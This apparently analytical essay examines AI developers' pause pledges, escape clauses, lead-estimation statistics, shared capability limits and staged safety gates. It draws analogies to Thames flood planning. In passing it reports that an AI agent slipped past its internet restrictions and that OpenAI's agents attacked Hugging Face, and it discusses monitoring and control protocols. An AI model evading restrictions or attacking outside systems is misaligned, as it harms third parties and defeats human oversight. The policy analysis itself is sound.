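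In November, after OpenAI's pause, its GPT-6.2 Astra scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index. This is mild evidence against the claim that even a short pause is ruinous, and it applies only to short pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay is an even weaker test. Lifland reports that in his group's model of AI progress, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

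A better test would be a pause of at least three months by a leading developer, with people watching for the following.

| Part of the argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on | They keep their release dates or bring them forward | They announce a matching delay |
| The weakest protections set the pace | Rivals shorten their testing or drop safeguards | Rivals slow down, because they had been copying the company that paused |
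| The company can no longer do safety research | Its safety researchers leave or lose computing power | It publishes more safety work than before |

Someone would need to record release dates, testing times and research budgets before the pause began, so that neither side could pick its evidence afterwards.

### The case for pausing anyway

Anthropic's theory of how it improves the industry is in tension with the argument against pausing. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in it. He thinks people underestimate this effect. If he is right, some rivals might copy a pause too. Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but a company gives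 up far less by embedding evaluators than by pausing, so his pledge doesn't show that rivals would match a larger sacrifice.

Another objection is that every developer can argue that a pause would hand the lead to someone less careful. Two companies can each believe that they are the careful one and that the other would misuse a lead. They can't both be right, but both will keep developing AI. Each may also be guessing at its rival's intentions from its own fears, as the Americans did with the German bomb. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If that is true across the industry, companies that make this argument often don't know how careful their rivals are.

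Altman has rejected competition as an excuse, at least in principle. In September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But he was defending a slower pace, and said explicitly that this didn't mean stopping. Williams and Freund expected a pause to warn other companies. If those companies heeded the warning, the result would be the one in the last row of the first table.

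The argument against pausing unilaterally is fairly strong if a company would stop for a year with a careless rival close behind. It is weak for a six-week pause, and weaker still for a company well ahead of its rivals. Anthropic accepts the last point, since its policy still requires a delay when it has a clear lead.

### A promise to step aside

The oldest and most demanding of these clauses is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance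 of success in ...".

OpenAI's clause has an indicator, a threshold and an action, which is more than most promises of its time had. But OpenAI didn't say who would estimate the chance of success or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious. If "success" means reaching AGI first, the threshold is also very hard to reach in a close race, which is what the clause was meant to prevent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that one of three evenly matched companies builds AGI within two years. Each then has a 30 percent chance of being first, so the clause wouldn't apply to any of them.

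The promise's current status is unclear. OpenAI referred back to it in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. But the five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) don't include it. The closest passage says that Altman expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals, here's what's changing* (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and noted that the promise to step aside was missing. In June 2026, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

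### Permission to relax

Anthropic's escape clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 wording, which let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The clause in the second version of the policy, from October 2024, was much broader. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

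Hardly any event would have met the 2023 condition, but an ordinary competitor with a good model and poor security could meet the 2024 one.

OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

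The public acknowledgement is an improvement because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used the clause. The comparison with the other developer is less reassuring, because if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still have stronger ones. The protection therefore comes almost entirely from the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. A clause about releases also does not cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally. Altman conceded in September that such frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models, and said that attention now had to shift to how companies develop them.

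Anthropic reversed its approach in February 2026, when it dropped its pause pledge. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because it doesn't have to add the strong protections that the old arrangement would have required it to keep.

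### The missing case in Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI R&D.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
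| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protections |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these requires a delay when rivals are level with Anthropic and at least one of them has weak protections, even if all the others have excellent ones. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that every rival has contained the risk. It might still have to copy a safeguard that is easy to adopt from a more careful competitor, but it could keep developing AI in the meantime.

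Anthropic also describes this situation in its introduction as the reason for rewriting the policy. The company has made binding promises for the cases where delay is relatively safe for it, but left the case that worries it most to its own judgment.

Anthropic may already be in that position. In November it announced that it had met the automated R&D threshold, based partly on future models, which Appendix A also covers if the company "will imminently develop" them. A clear lead looks unlikely on the public evidence, since Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Strong evidence about every rival's safeguards would also be hard to get if, as OpenAI says, companies don't know one another's standards. Anthropic could have private evidence to the contrary, but outsiders can't check it.

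Anthropic would still have some duties in the missing case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high, and justifies continuing partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must say so in its Risk Report. It must also report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. These duties would make it embarrassing to rely on rivals' carelessness, but the company could still continue without slowing down.

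Leaving this case open is defensible because a solitary pause is most likely to backfire here, so an automatic pause might do harm. But Anthropic could commit to a smaller action. Whenever a Risk Report relies on rivals' weak protections, the company would have 30 days to publish an offer stating which protection it wants to add, how many weeks of delay that would require, and which competitors would have to accept the same delay. If they all accepted, Anthropic would have to add the protection.

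A company that makes an offer like this gives up little unless the others accept, and if one of them refuses, the public learns which. Competition law might be an obstacle. Altman says companies don't need an antitrust exemption before they start giving the public more confidence in their safety, but an agreement between rivals to delay their products is legally riskier than sharing safety methods.

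### Why a lead is seldom clear enough

Even in the situations Appendix A does cover, the evidence may rarely be good enough. Suppose a company is really 4 months ahead of its nearest rival. It can only estimate this lead, with a standard error of 3 months, so about two thirds of such estimates would fall between 1 and 7 months. It has promised to delay if it is 95 percent confident that it is ahead.

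To be that confident, it needs an estimated lead of at least 1.645 standard errors, or 4.9 months. Its true lead is smaller than that, so the estimate has to be too high by luck. The chance is

P(trigger fires) = Φ(true lead / standard error − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a normally distributed quantity is below a given value. For a lead of 4 months, this is Φ(−0.31), or 38 percent.

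| True lead | Standard error of 3 months | Standard error of 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 2 months | 16% | 38% |
| 4 months | 38% | 85% |
| 8 months | 85% | Over 99% |

An error of 3 months is realistic. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress and corresponds to a standard error of nearly 4 months for this one model. Testing two models on the same tasks would remove much of the error, but the models that matter are a rival's unreleased ones, which a company usually can't test.

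The real promise is harder to trigger than the example. Anthropic has to believe that its lead is significant. If that means at least 2 months, the company needs an estimate of at least 6.9 months, and the chance of getting one falls from 38 percent to 16 percent. The evidence must also cover every competitor. Without that 2-month minimum, if three rivals are each really 4 months behind and the errors in the three estimates are independent, the chance of being confident about all of them is 5 percent. Such errors are usually correlated, so the true chance would be between 5 and 38 percent.

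A delay is also easier to end than to start, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead to begin one but can resume development as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant. Suppose the company re-estimates its lead after a month and resumes if the estimate is below 2 months. If the true lead is still 4 months, there is a 25 percent chance that it will resume purely because of an error in the estimate. A company that delays while its rival continues also loses its lead month by month, so a 4-month lead allows at most 4 months of safety work.

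Companies could make such a trigger more useful by requiring less certainty. At 80 percent confidence, the trigger in the example would fire 69 percent of the time. It would also fire 20 percent of the time when the companies were level, which might be acceptable if the action were a delay of a few weeks. Better evidence would help even more. If embedded evaluators at both companies ran the same tests on unreleased models and halved the standard error, the trigger would fire 85 percent of the time with no more false alarms.

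Reversing the burden of proof, as in Anthropic's old policy, would make the biggest difference. If the company had to delay unless it was 95 percent confident that it had *no* lead, it would delay more than 99 percent of the time with a true lead of 4 months. But it would also delay 95 percent of the time when it was level with its rival. With evidence this poor, whether the company delays depends largely on what the rule requires when it is unsure.

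### Shared limits on capability

A joint trigger avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on how capable each company's own system is, so no company has to work out who is ahead. The companies instead have to agree on a limit, measure capability in the same way, and check that everyone keeps to the limit.

OpenAI proposed such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026. It says the industry should limit how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers should also demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The proposal builds on Pachocki's call for common limits eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people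 can reliably monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

The main measure would be perplexity, alongside other evaluations. If a model reads a text in N pieces and gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on, then

perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pN))^(1/N)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score 2. Companies split text into pieces differently, which can change the score considerably. If two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each giving the whole text a probability of e^−2600, one that splits it into 1,300 pieces scores 7.4 and one that splits it into 1,600 scores 5.1. The second looks much more capable, although it isn't. Evaluators can correct this by averaging over characters instead of pieces, as long as everyone uses the same text and no model has seen it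 in training.

Another weakness, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki has acknowledged this gap, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. A company could therefore hold its base model at the limit and keep making the finished system more capable. To catch this, an evaluator would also have to test the finished system on difficult tasks and measure what share of planted misbehaviour the company's monitors detect. The limit relative to people also needs a human comparison, which perplexity doesn't provide.

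Like Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's post doesn't give a number for the first limit or say who would verify it. InfoCom adds that the post doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't confirm them. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

The idea is older than the post. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that companies might collectively agree to limit the growth of AI capability, and called for an international body to inspect systems, require audits and test compliance, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported at the time. They admitted that they didn't yet know how the public could decide on the bounds for such systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI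 says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes a June 2026 call for coordinated action that includes "slowing frontier development when needed". The latest proposal has a more definite measure than the one from 2023, but it doesn't provide for inspectors.

An evaluator that every participating company accepts could supply the inspectors. They would run the same code on each company's models, on its premises, before the company used a new model internally. The agreement would also need a rule for companies that don't join, because otherwise one developer could undo it by staying out. For example, the agreement could take effect once every developer within six months of the frontier had signed. If an outsider later passed the limit, the members would have 30 days to decide publicly whether to keep the limit.

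### Thresholds set by an agency

Amodei published his proposals a few hours before OpenAI's. He would rely on law, with a government agency setting the thresholds. According to Lifland, who quotes his essay at length, the government could block the training, internal use or public release of models that reach certain capability levels without corresponding improvements in safety and security. It would follow a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

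To apply such a threshold, an agency has to know when a company begins training a major new model or using one internally, what the model can do, and how good the protections are. Amodei would require companies to assess the risks at each of those points. Government agencies or third parties they license would test the models, and embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the safeguards worked as described. This is the most complete verification plan of the three. It also removes the need to estimate American companies' leads over one another, because the same rule would apply to all of them.

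The proposal's weak point is that the government must judge whether safety has improved enough. Lifland thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips and hours without deciding whether a model is safe, so companies would have less to argue about. However, a cap would restrict safety research along with dangerous research, and better algorithms would gradually let companies do more within it.

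American law also can't bind Chinese developers. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but the hotline wouldn't reveal that a developer had quietly passed a capability threshold.

### If talks with China fail

The AI Futures Project's plan, as Lifland describes it, starts with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research and development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down too.

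The plan is unusual because it includes a fallback in case its main assumption, that a deal is possible, is false. The main plan and the fallback would need different evidence.

| Stage | What people must be able to observe | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before a deal | Whether American companies have stopped large training runs and research | American inspectors and embedded evaluators |
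| Deal with China | Large computing centres in both countries, and what they are running | Inspectors from both countries or an international body |
| No deal | How far behind Chinese developers are | American intelligence agencies and outside testers, without Chinese help |

The switch from negotiating to racing is the least definite part. Lifland's summary sets no deadline for the talks to succeed, and "seems determined to race" is open to interpretation. Someone who wanted to resume could declare failure after a month, or the talks could go on indefinitely because someone who wanted to stay paused kept asking for another round. The two governments could agree at the start that the talks have failed if inspectors from each country haven't visited at least one large computing centre in the other within twelve months. A visit wouldn't prove good faith, but a government that refused every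 visit for a year would be unlikely to accept a verified slowdown.

If the talks did fail, the United States would again have to estimate its lead. Suppose it estimates that it is 7 months ahead, with a standard error of 3 months, and wants to be 95 percent confident of staying ahead. It has to keep 4.9 months in reserve, so it can slow down by about two months in total. With an estimated lead of 4 months, it couldn't slow down at all. If better intelligence reduced the standard error on the 7-month lead to 1 month, the reserve would shrink to 1.6 months, and the United States could spend more than three extra months on safety without a greater risk of falling behind.

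## Committing in stages

The AI Futures Project would try to negotiate with China before letting American developers race, so the riskiest step in its plan comes after a test of whether a deal is possible. Planners can often divide other plans into stages in the same way, with a *gate* before the costly or irreversible part. A gate is a point that people may pass only if stated conditions are met.

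### What a stage is worth

Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on automated safety research, which will pay off only if AI agents can do the work reliably. Success would be worth $250 million, and the developer puts the chance of it at 40 percent. In millions of dollars, committing everything now is worth

0.4 × 250 − 100 = 0

The developer could instead spend $20 million on a pilot that shows whether the agents are reliable, and then $90 million on the full programme only if they are. This is worth

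0.4 × (250 − 90) − 20 = 44

The staged plan costs $10 million more than committing at once if the agents are reliable, but saves $80 million if they aren't. The pilot is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability that they are reliable is below about 89 percent. At 90 percent, committing at once has an expected value of $125 million, compared with $124 million for staging.

Delay can remove it too. If the pilot takes a year and the results are worth only $140 million by then, perhaps because a rival has published them first, the staged plan is worth 0.4 × (140 − 90) − 20, which is zero. A developer that expects an even bigger loss from waiting shouldn't run the pilot.

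Both calculations assume the pilot is a perfect test. Suppose instead that it succeeds 90 percent of the time when the agents are reliable and 20 percent of the time when they aren't. The developer will sometimes abandon a good programme and sometimes pay for a bad one, so the value of staging falls from 44 to about 27. If the pilot were no better than a coin toss, staging would lose 15.

They also leave out harm to other people. If a failed programme would do $100 million of damage outside the company, committing now at 90 percent is worth 115 to society, while staging is still worth 124. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore skip some gates that the public would want it to keep.

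### What to do before any trigger fires

A gate postpones a commitment, but some preparations have to start before it. Shaping actions, which protect an assumption, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, both begin before anyone knows whether the assumption will fail. Dewar and colleagues explain hedging with a picnic. The hosts can't stop the rain, but they can clear a space indoors, decide who will carry what, and put the barbecue under the eaves. They can leave the table outside until the rain starts.

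Their business example is a gas platform that Shell considered building in the North Atlantic, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union selling much more gas to Europe and driving prices down. Shell then worked harder to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies while prices were high. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Shell also began research on a cleaner petrol that it could sell at a higher price. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action, but it looks at least as much like a hedge, since better petrol wouldn't have kept the price of oil up.

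For AI plans, the two kinds of action might look like this.

| Assumption | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| An extra year or two gives safety work enough time | Move researchers from capability work to safety work | Draft a plan and a budget for a slowdown of five years |
| Chinese models trail by 6 to 12 months | Protect model weights from theft | Train inspectors for a possible agreement with China |
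| Human reviewers catch serious faults in code that agents write | Give reviewers more time and better tools | Keep enough engineers in practice to work without the agents |

Anthropic is already doing some of this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capability research. An open letter by employees of AI companies, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asks governments for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. A government could fund such tools as a hedge, without having decided to slow anything down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank IFP, Fist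 and Khan respond to the same letter with measures they think governments would seldom regret, even if the letter is wrong about the pace of AI.

No one has the resources to take every precaution, so Dewar and colleagues offer two questions for deciding which to take now. The first is whether there will be a warning that the assumption is failing. If there will be, the second is whether the warning will come early enough to complete the action. If there won't be, the second is whether planners could complete the action quickly enough after the assumption fails. If the answer to the second question is no, planners should act now.

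A developer has to start work immediately on securing a model's weights, because good security takes many months to build and thieves won't give any warning. The developer can wait before requiring human approval for every change that agents make to training code, because tests with planted faults should give some warning and an engineer can change the permissions in a day.

Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, but it may provoke an attack. A government that openly prepared to race China in case talks failed could convince China that the talks weren't serious. Training inspectors doesn't create this risk, because they would be useful only if the talks succeeded.

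### Planning a government's response without a forecast

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way for governments to choose preparations without first agreeing on which crisis is likely. They look for capabilities that would be useful in many different crises, as defence and homeland-security planners have long done. A capability here is something a government can do, such as cutting off a dangerous model's computing power.

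Mengesha and colleagues begin with scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Planners who list whatever scenarios come to mind will probably list too many of one kind. Of the 15 scenarios that American homeland-security planners used in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose three yes-or-no distinctions for each kind of crisis, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

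For each capability in each scenario, raters then decide whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply its own rule to the results. A cautious one might want only capabilities that help without harming bystanders, while another might want whatever is essential in the worst cases.

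The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and stresses that the numbers are illustrative. Getting institutions moving ranked near the top under most rules, as did acting jointly with other countries. Raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If a government had a 90 percent chance of being ready with each of the 12, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28 percent chance of being ready with all of them.

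Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking is similar under most rules, governments could act before they agree on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. This would be very useful, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Four of the five rules in their main comparison accept any capability with an effectiveness score of at least 2, so some of the agreement comes from the rules themselves. The fifth accepts only a score of 3, and under it stopping the deployment of a model becomes the top capability, while getting institutions moving falls almost to zero.

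This method can replace triggers for cheap preparations that are useful in nearly every crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators the government could rely on. A government gains nothing by waiting for an indicator before doing either. The method could also have helped with Britain's pandemic planning, because large-scale testing and tracing would have scored well across many diseases without anyone having to predict a coronavirus.

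It can't replace triggers for actions that are expensive or intrusive. A government may want the legal power and technical means to shut down a large computing centre, but it still has to decide when to use them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not specify triggers" and doesn't show when to invest in capabilities needed only in some futures. A trigger can determine the timing, and a list of capabilities can show whether the government could carry out the trigger's action. The scenarios also go out of date, so Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit them when agreed signposts appear.

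### London's flood defences

Flood planners have made staged commitments work over much longer periods. In 2012, England's Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for protecting London and the land along the estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. The main difficulty was that nobody knew how far the sea would rise. The planners worked with an increase of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but wanted a plan that could cope with as much as 2.7 metres.

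In the early decades, the agency and its partners maintain and raise the existing walls, which is worthwhile under almost any forecast. After that, the plan branches into several pathways. London could keep improving the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that have protected it since 1982. It could also add areas where floodwater can spread safely, or build a new barrier further downstream, with or without locks. Planning authorities reserve riverside land that later defences might need, which costs little compared with a barrier and keeps the larger options available.

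The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the walls, how often the Barrier closes, and how many people and buildings are on the floodplain. It uses them to estimate when the current defences will reach their limit, then subtracts the time a replacement takes:

latest decision date = date the limit is reached − lead time

As a made-up example, suppose the defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and a new barrier takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, the defences will reach their limit in 75 years and the decision can wait 45 years. If the rate is half as high again, at 12 millimetres a year, they will reach it in 50 years and the decision can wait only 20 years, less than half as long.

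Thirty years is realistic, since the Thames Barrier came into operation 29 years after the 1953 North Sea flood that led to it. The agency checks its indicators about every five years and reviews the whole plan about every ten. After the first full review, it published an update in 2023 that moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The update also calls for a decision by 2040 on what should follow the present Barrier, so that it can be ready by 2070.

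This is close to a complete set of triggers, and the plan changed in response to new evidence. But its hardest commitment is still untested, because nobody yet knows whether a government will pay for a new barrier in 2040.

Sea level is also much easier to track than AI. The tide gauge at Sheerness, in the estuary, has records going back to 1832, and other gauges and satellites provide a check. Everyone can measure sea level in millimetres, a scale with no upper limit. Measuring the sea doesn't change it, and no company profits from misreporting its level.

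The greatest difference is in speed. Global sea level is rising by around 4 millimetres a year, or 12 centimetres over the 30 years it might take to build a barrier. An AI capability that doubles every four months grows almost fivefold during a nine-month project to build a safeguard. Unlike building a sea barrier, planning for AI can also change the speed of what it prepares for, because a developer that expects to face a gate next year may hurry to get past it.

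Flood indicators still need interpreting. In the winter of 2013–14 the Barrier closed 50 times, far more than usual, but mostly because rivers were in flood. Melting ice sheets could also raise the sea faster than past records suggest. AI planners face similar problems with much less time to resolve them. They can still prepare early, as flood planners did by protecting riverside land. For a developer, this could mean building secure facilities and training evaluators, which take a long time to prepare and would be useful on several pathways.

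### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

AI developers introduced several gates of their own in 2026. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, that the delay freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

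The start of pretraining is a good place for a gate, because a developer that stops there has not yet used the computing power and has no new weights that could be stolen. But "satisfied" is a vague condition. The count of 18,000 issues doesn't help much, because it doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain. A firmer condition might be that outside testers spend 30 days trying to steal an existing model's weights and fail.

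*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 14-day wait that starts after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier." The wait covers research meant to make later models more capable and exempts work on alignment, security and other safety problems. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

The 60 to 90 days he recommends would be a legal requirement for frontier developers but not for smaller companies, again with an exemption for safety work. It would apply only to much more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend it.

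How much a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one did, a company that waits two weeks to use it loses a little over two days of progress, and one that waits 60 to 90 days loses 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, those losses rise to 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The wait therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating its work most, as a speed limit on self-improvement should. However, a 14-day wait has only a small effect in either case.

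A longer wait is probably worth more as time for testing. An evaluation by METR takes at least one or two weeks, so 14 days allow for one at most. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days. But a waiting period by itself ends on schedule whatever the tests find. To make it a gate, Anthropic would have to add a condition, for example that an evaluator has tested the model for sabotage and found no serious problem. The wait would then continue if the evaluator needed more time.

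The exemption is harder to design. Anthropic has good reason to want its best model working on safety, but the same experiment can advance both safety and capabilities. Research that makes agents follow instructions more reliably is safety work, and it also makes them better at building the next model. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge such cases, but that Anthropic currently decides them itself.

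### OpenAI's safety cases

On September 28, 2026, eight days after an agent slipped past its internet restrictions, OpenAI proposed a different kind of gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats safety cases as a "north star" to work towards, because each new level of capability brings surprises that make AI hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

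Under the procedure that Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team explains how it will prevent bad behaviour from developing, contain the model and monitor it. Someone else then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and separately assesses the risk, and the team has to answer it. Finally, senior leaders, including research leadership, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

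A run can also be stopped after it has started. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a run than to continue it, which is appropriate when wrongly continuing could have severe consequences. The dissenting report should help too, since a reviewer who reads only the training team's argument may not notice what it leaves out. Auditors are supposed to have enough access to check the case, and OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines don't specify how much risk is too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doesn't know whether the procedure would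 be enough, but thinks it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented it.

OpenAI had already made one decision in stages in August. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The smaller runs served the same purpose as the $20 million pilot, although a larger run may still produce behaviour that smaller ones don't.

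By November OpenAI had extended the idea to a model's whole lifecycle. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. In the first stage, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment. The company's safety advisers and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine these decisions, so it is unclear when they must.

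The main gates differ in what opens them and who decides.

| Gate | What opens it | Who decides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Satisfactory progress on safety and security, in January at the earliest | Anthropic | Training and release of models it has already pretrained |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Time | Anthropic | Alignment, security and safety work |
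| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days, unless extended | A qualified agency can extend it | Safety work and smaller companies |
| OpenAI's safety case | A case that no senior reviewer vetoes | OpenAI's senior leaders | Pretraining |

Some people think gates like these are too weak because they are all meant to open eventually. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. If no test could show that such a system was safe, Casar would be right that staging is pointless, since a stage is useful only for what people learn before the next one.

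### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay.

Anthropic's share prospectus partly answers this. The company filed it publicly on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's announcement, and disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

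The disclosure is good evidence that a delay happened, and it probably refers to the one Amodei announced. It is poor evidence of how long the delay lasted or what it achieved, because published accounts of the prospectus give no original start date. The reason given for the delay also expanded, from security in October to security and alignment in November.

Anthropic sounded more reluctant when it addressed investors in the same document. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic intended to slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thinks that its business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic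 expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, the 14-day wait slows the work the company is counting on, and staff will be under pressure to interpret the exemption generously.

Outsiders could check all of this with fairly little effort. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, so its evaluators could record the planned start of each large training run and publish it alongside the actual start. For the 14-day wait, Anthropic could log every job that uses the new model, and an evaluator could examine a random sample of 50 jobs logged as exempt. If one in ten exempt jobs was really capability research, the chance of finding no such jobs in the sample would be about half a percent.

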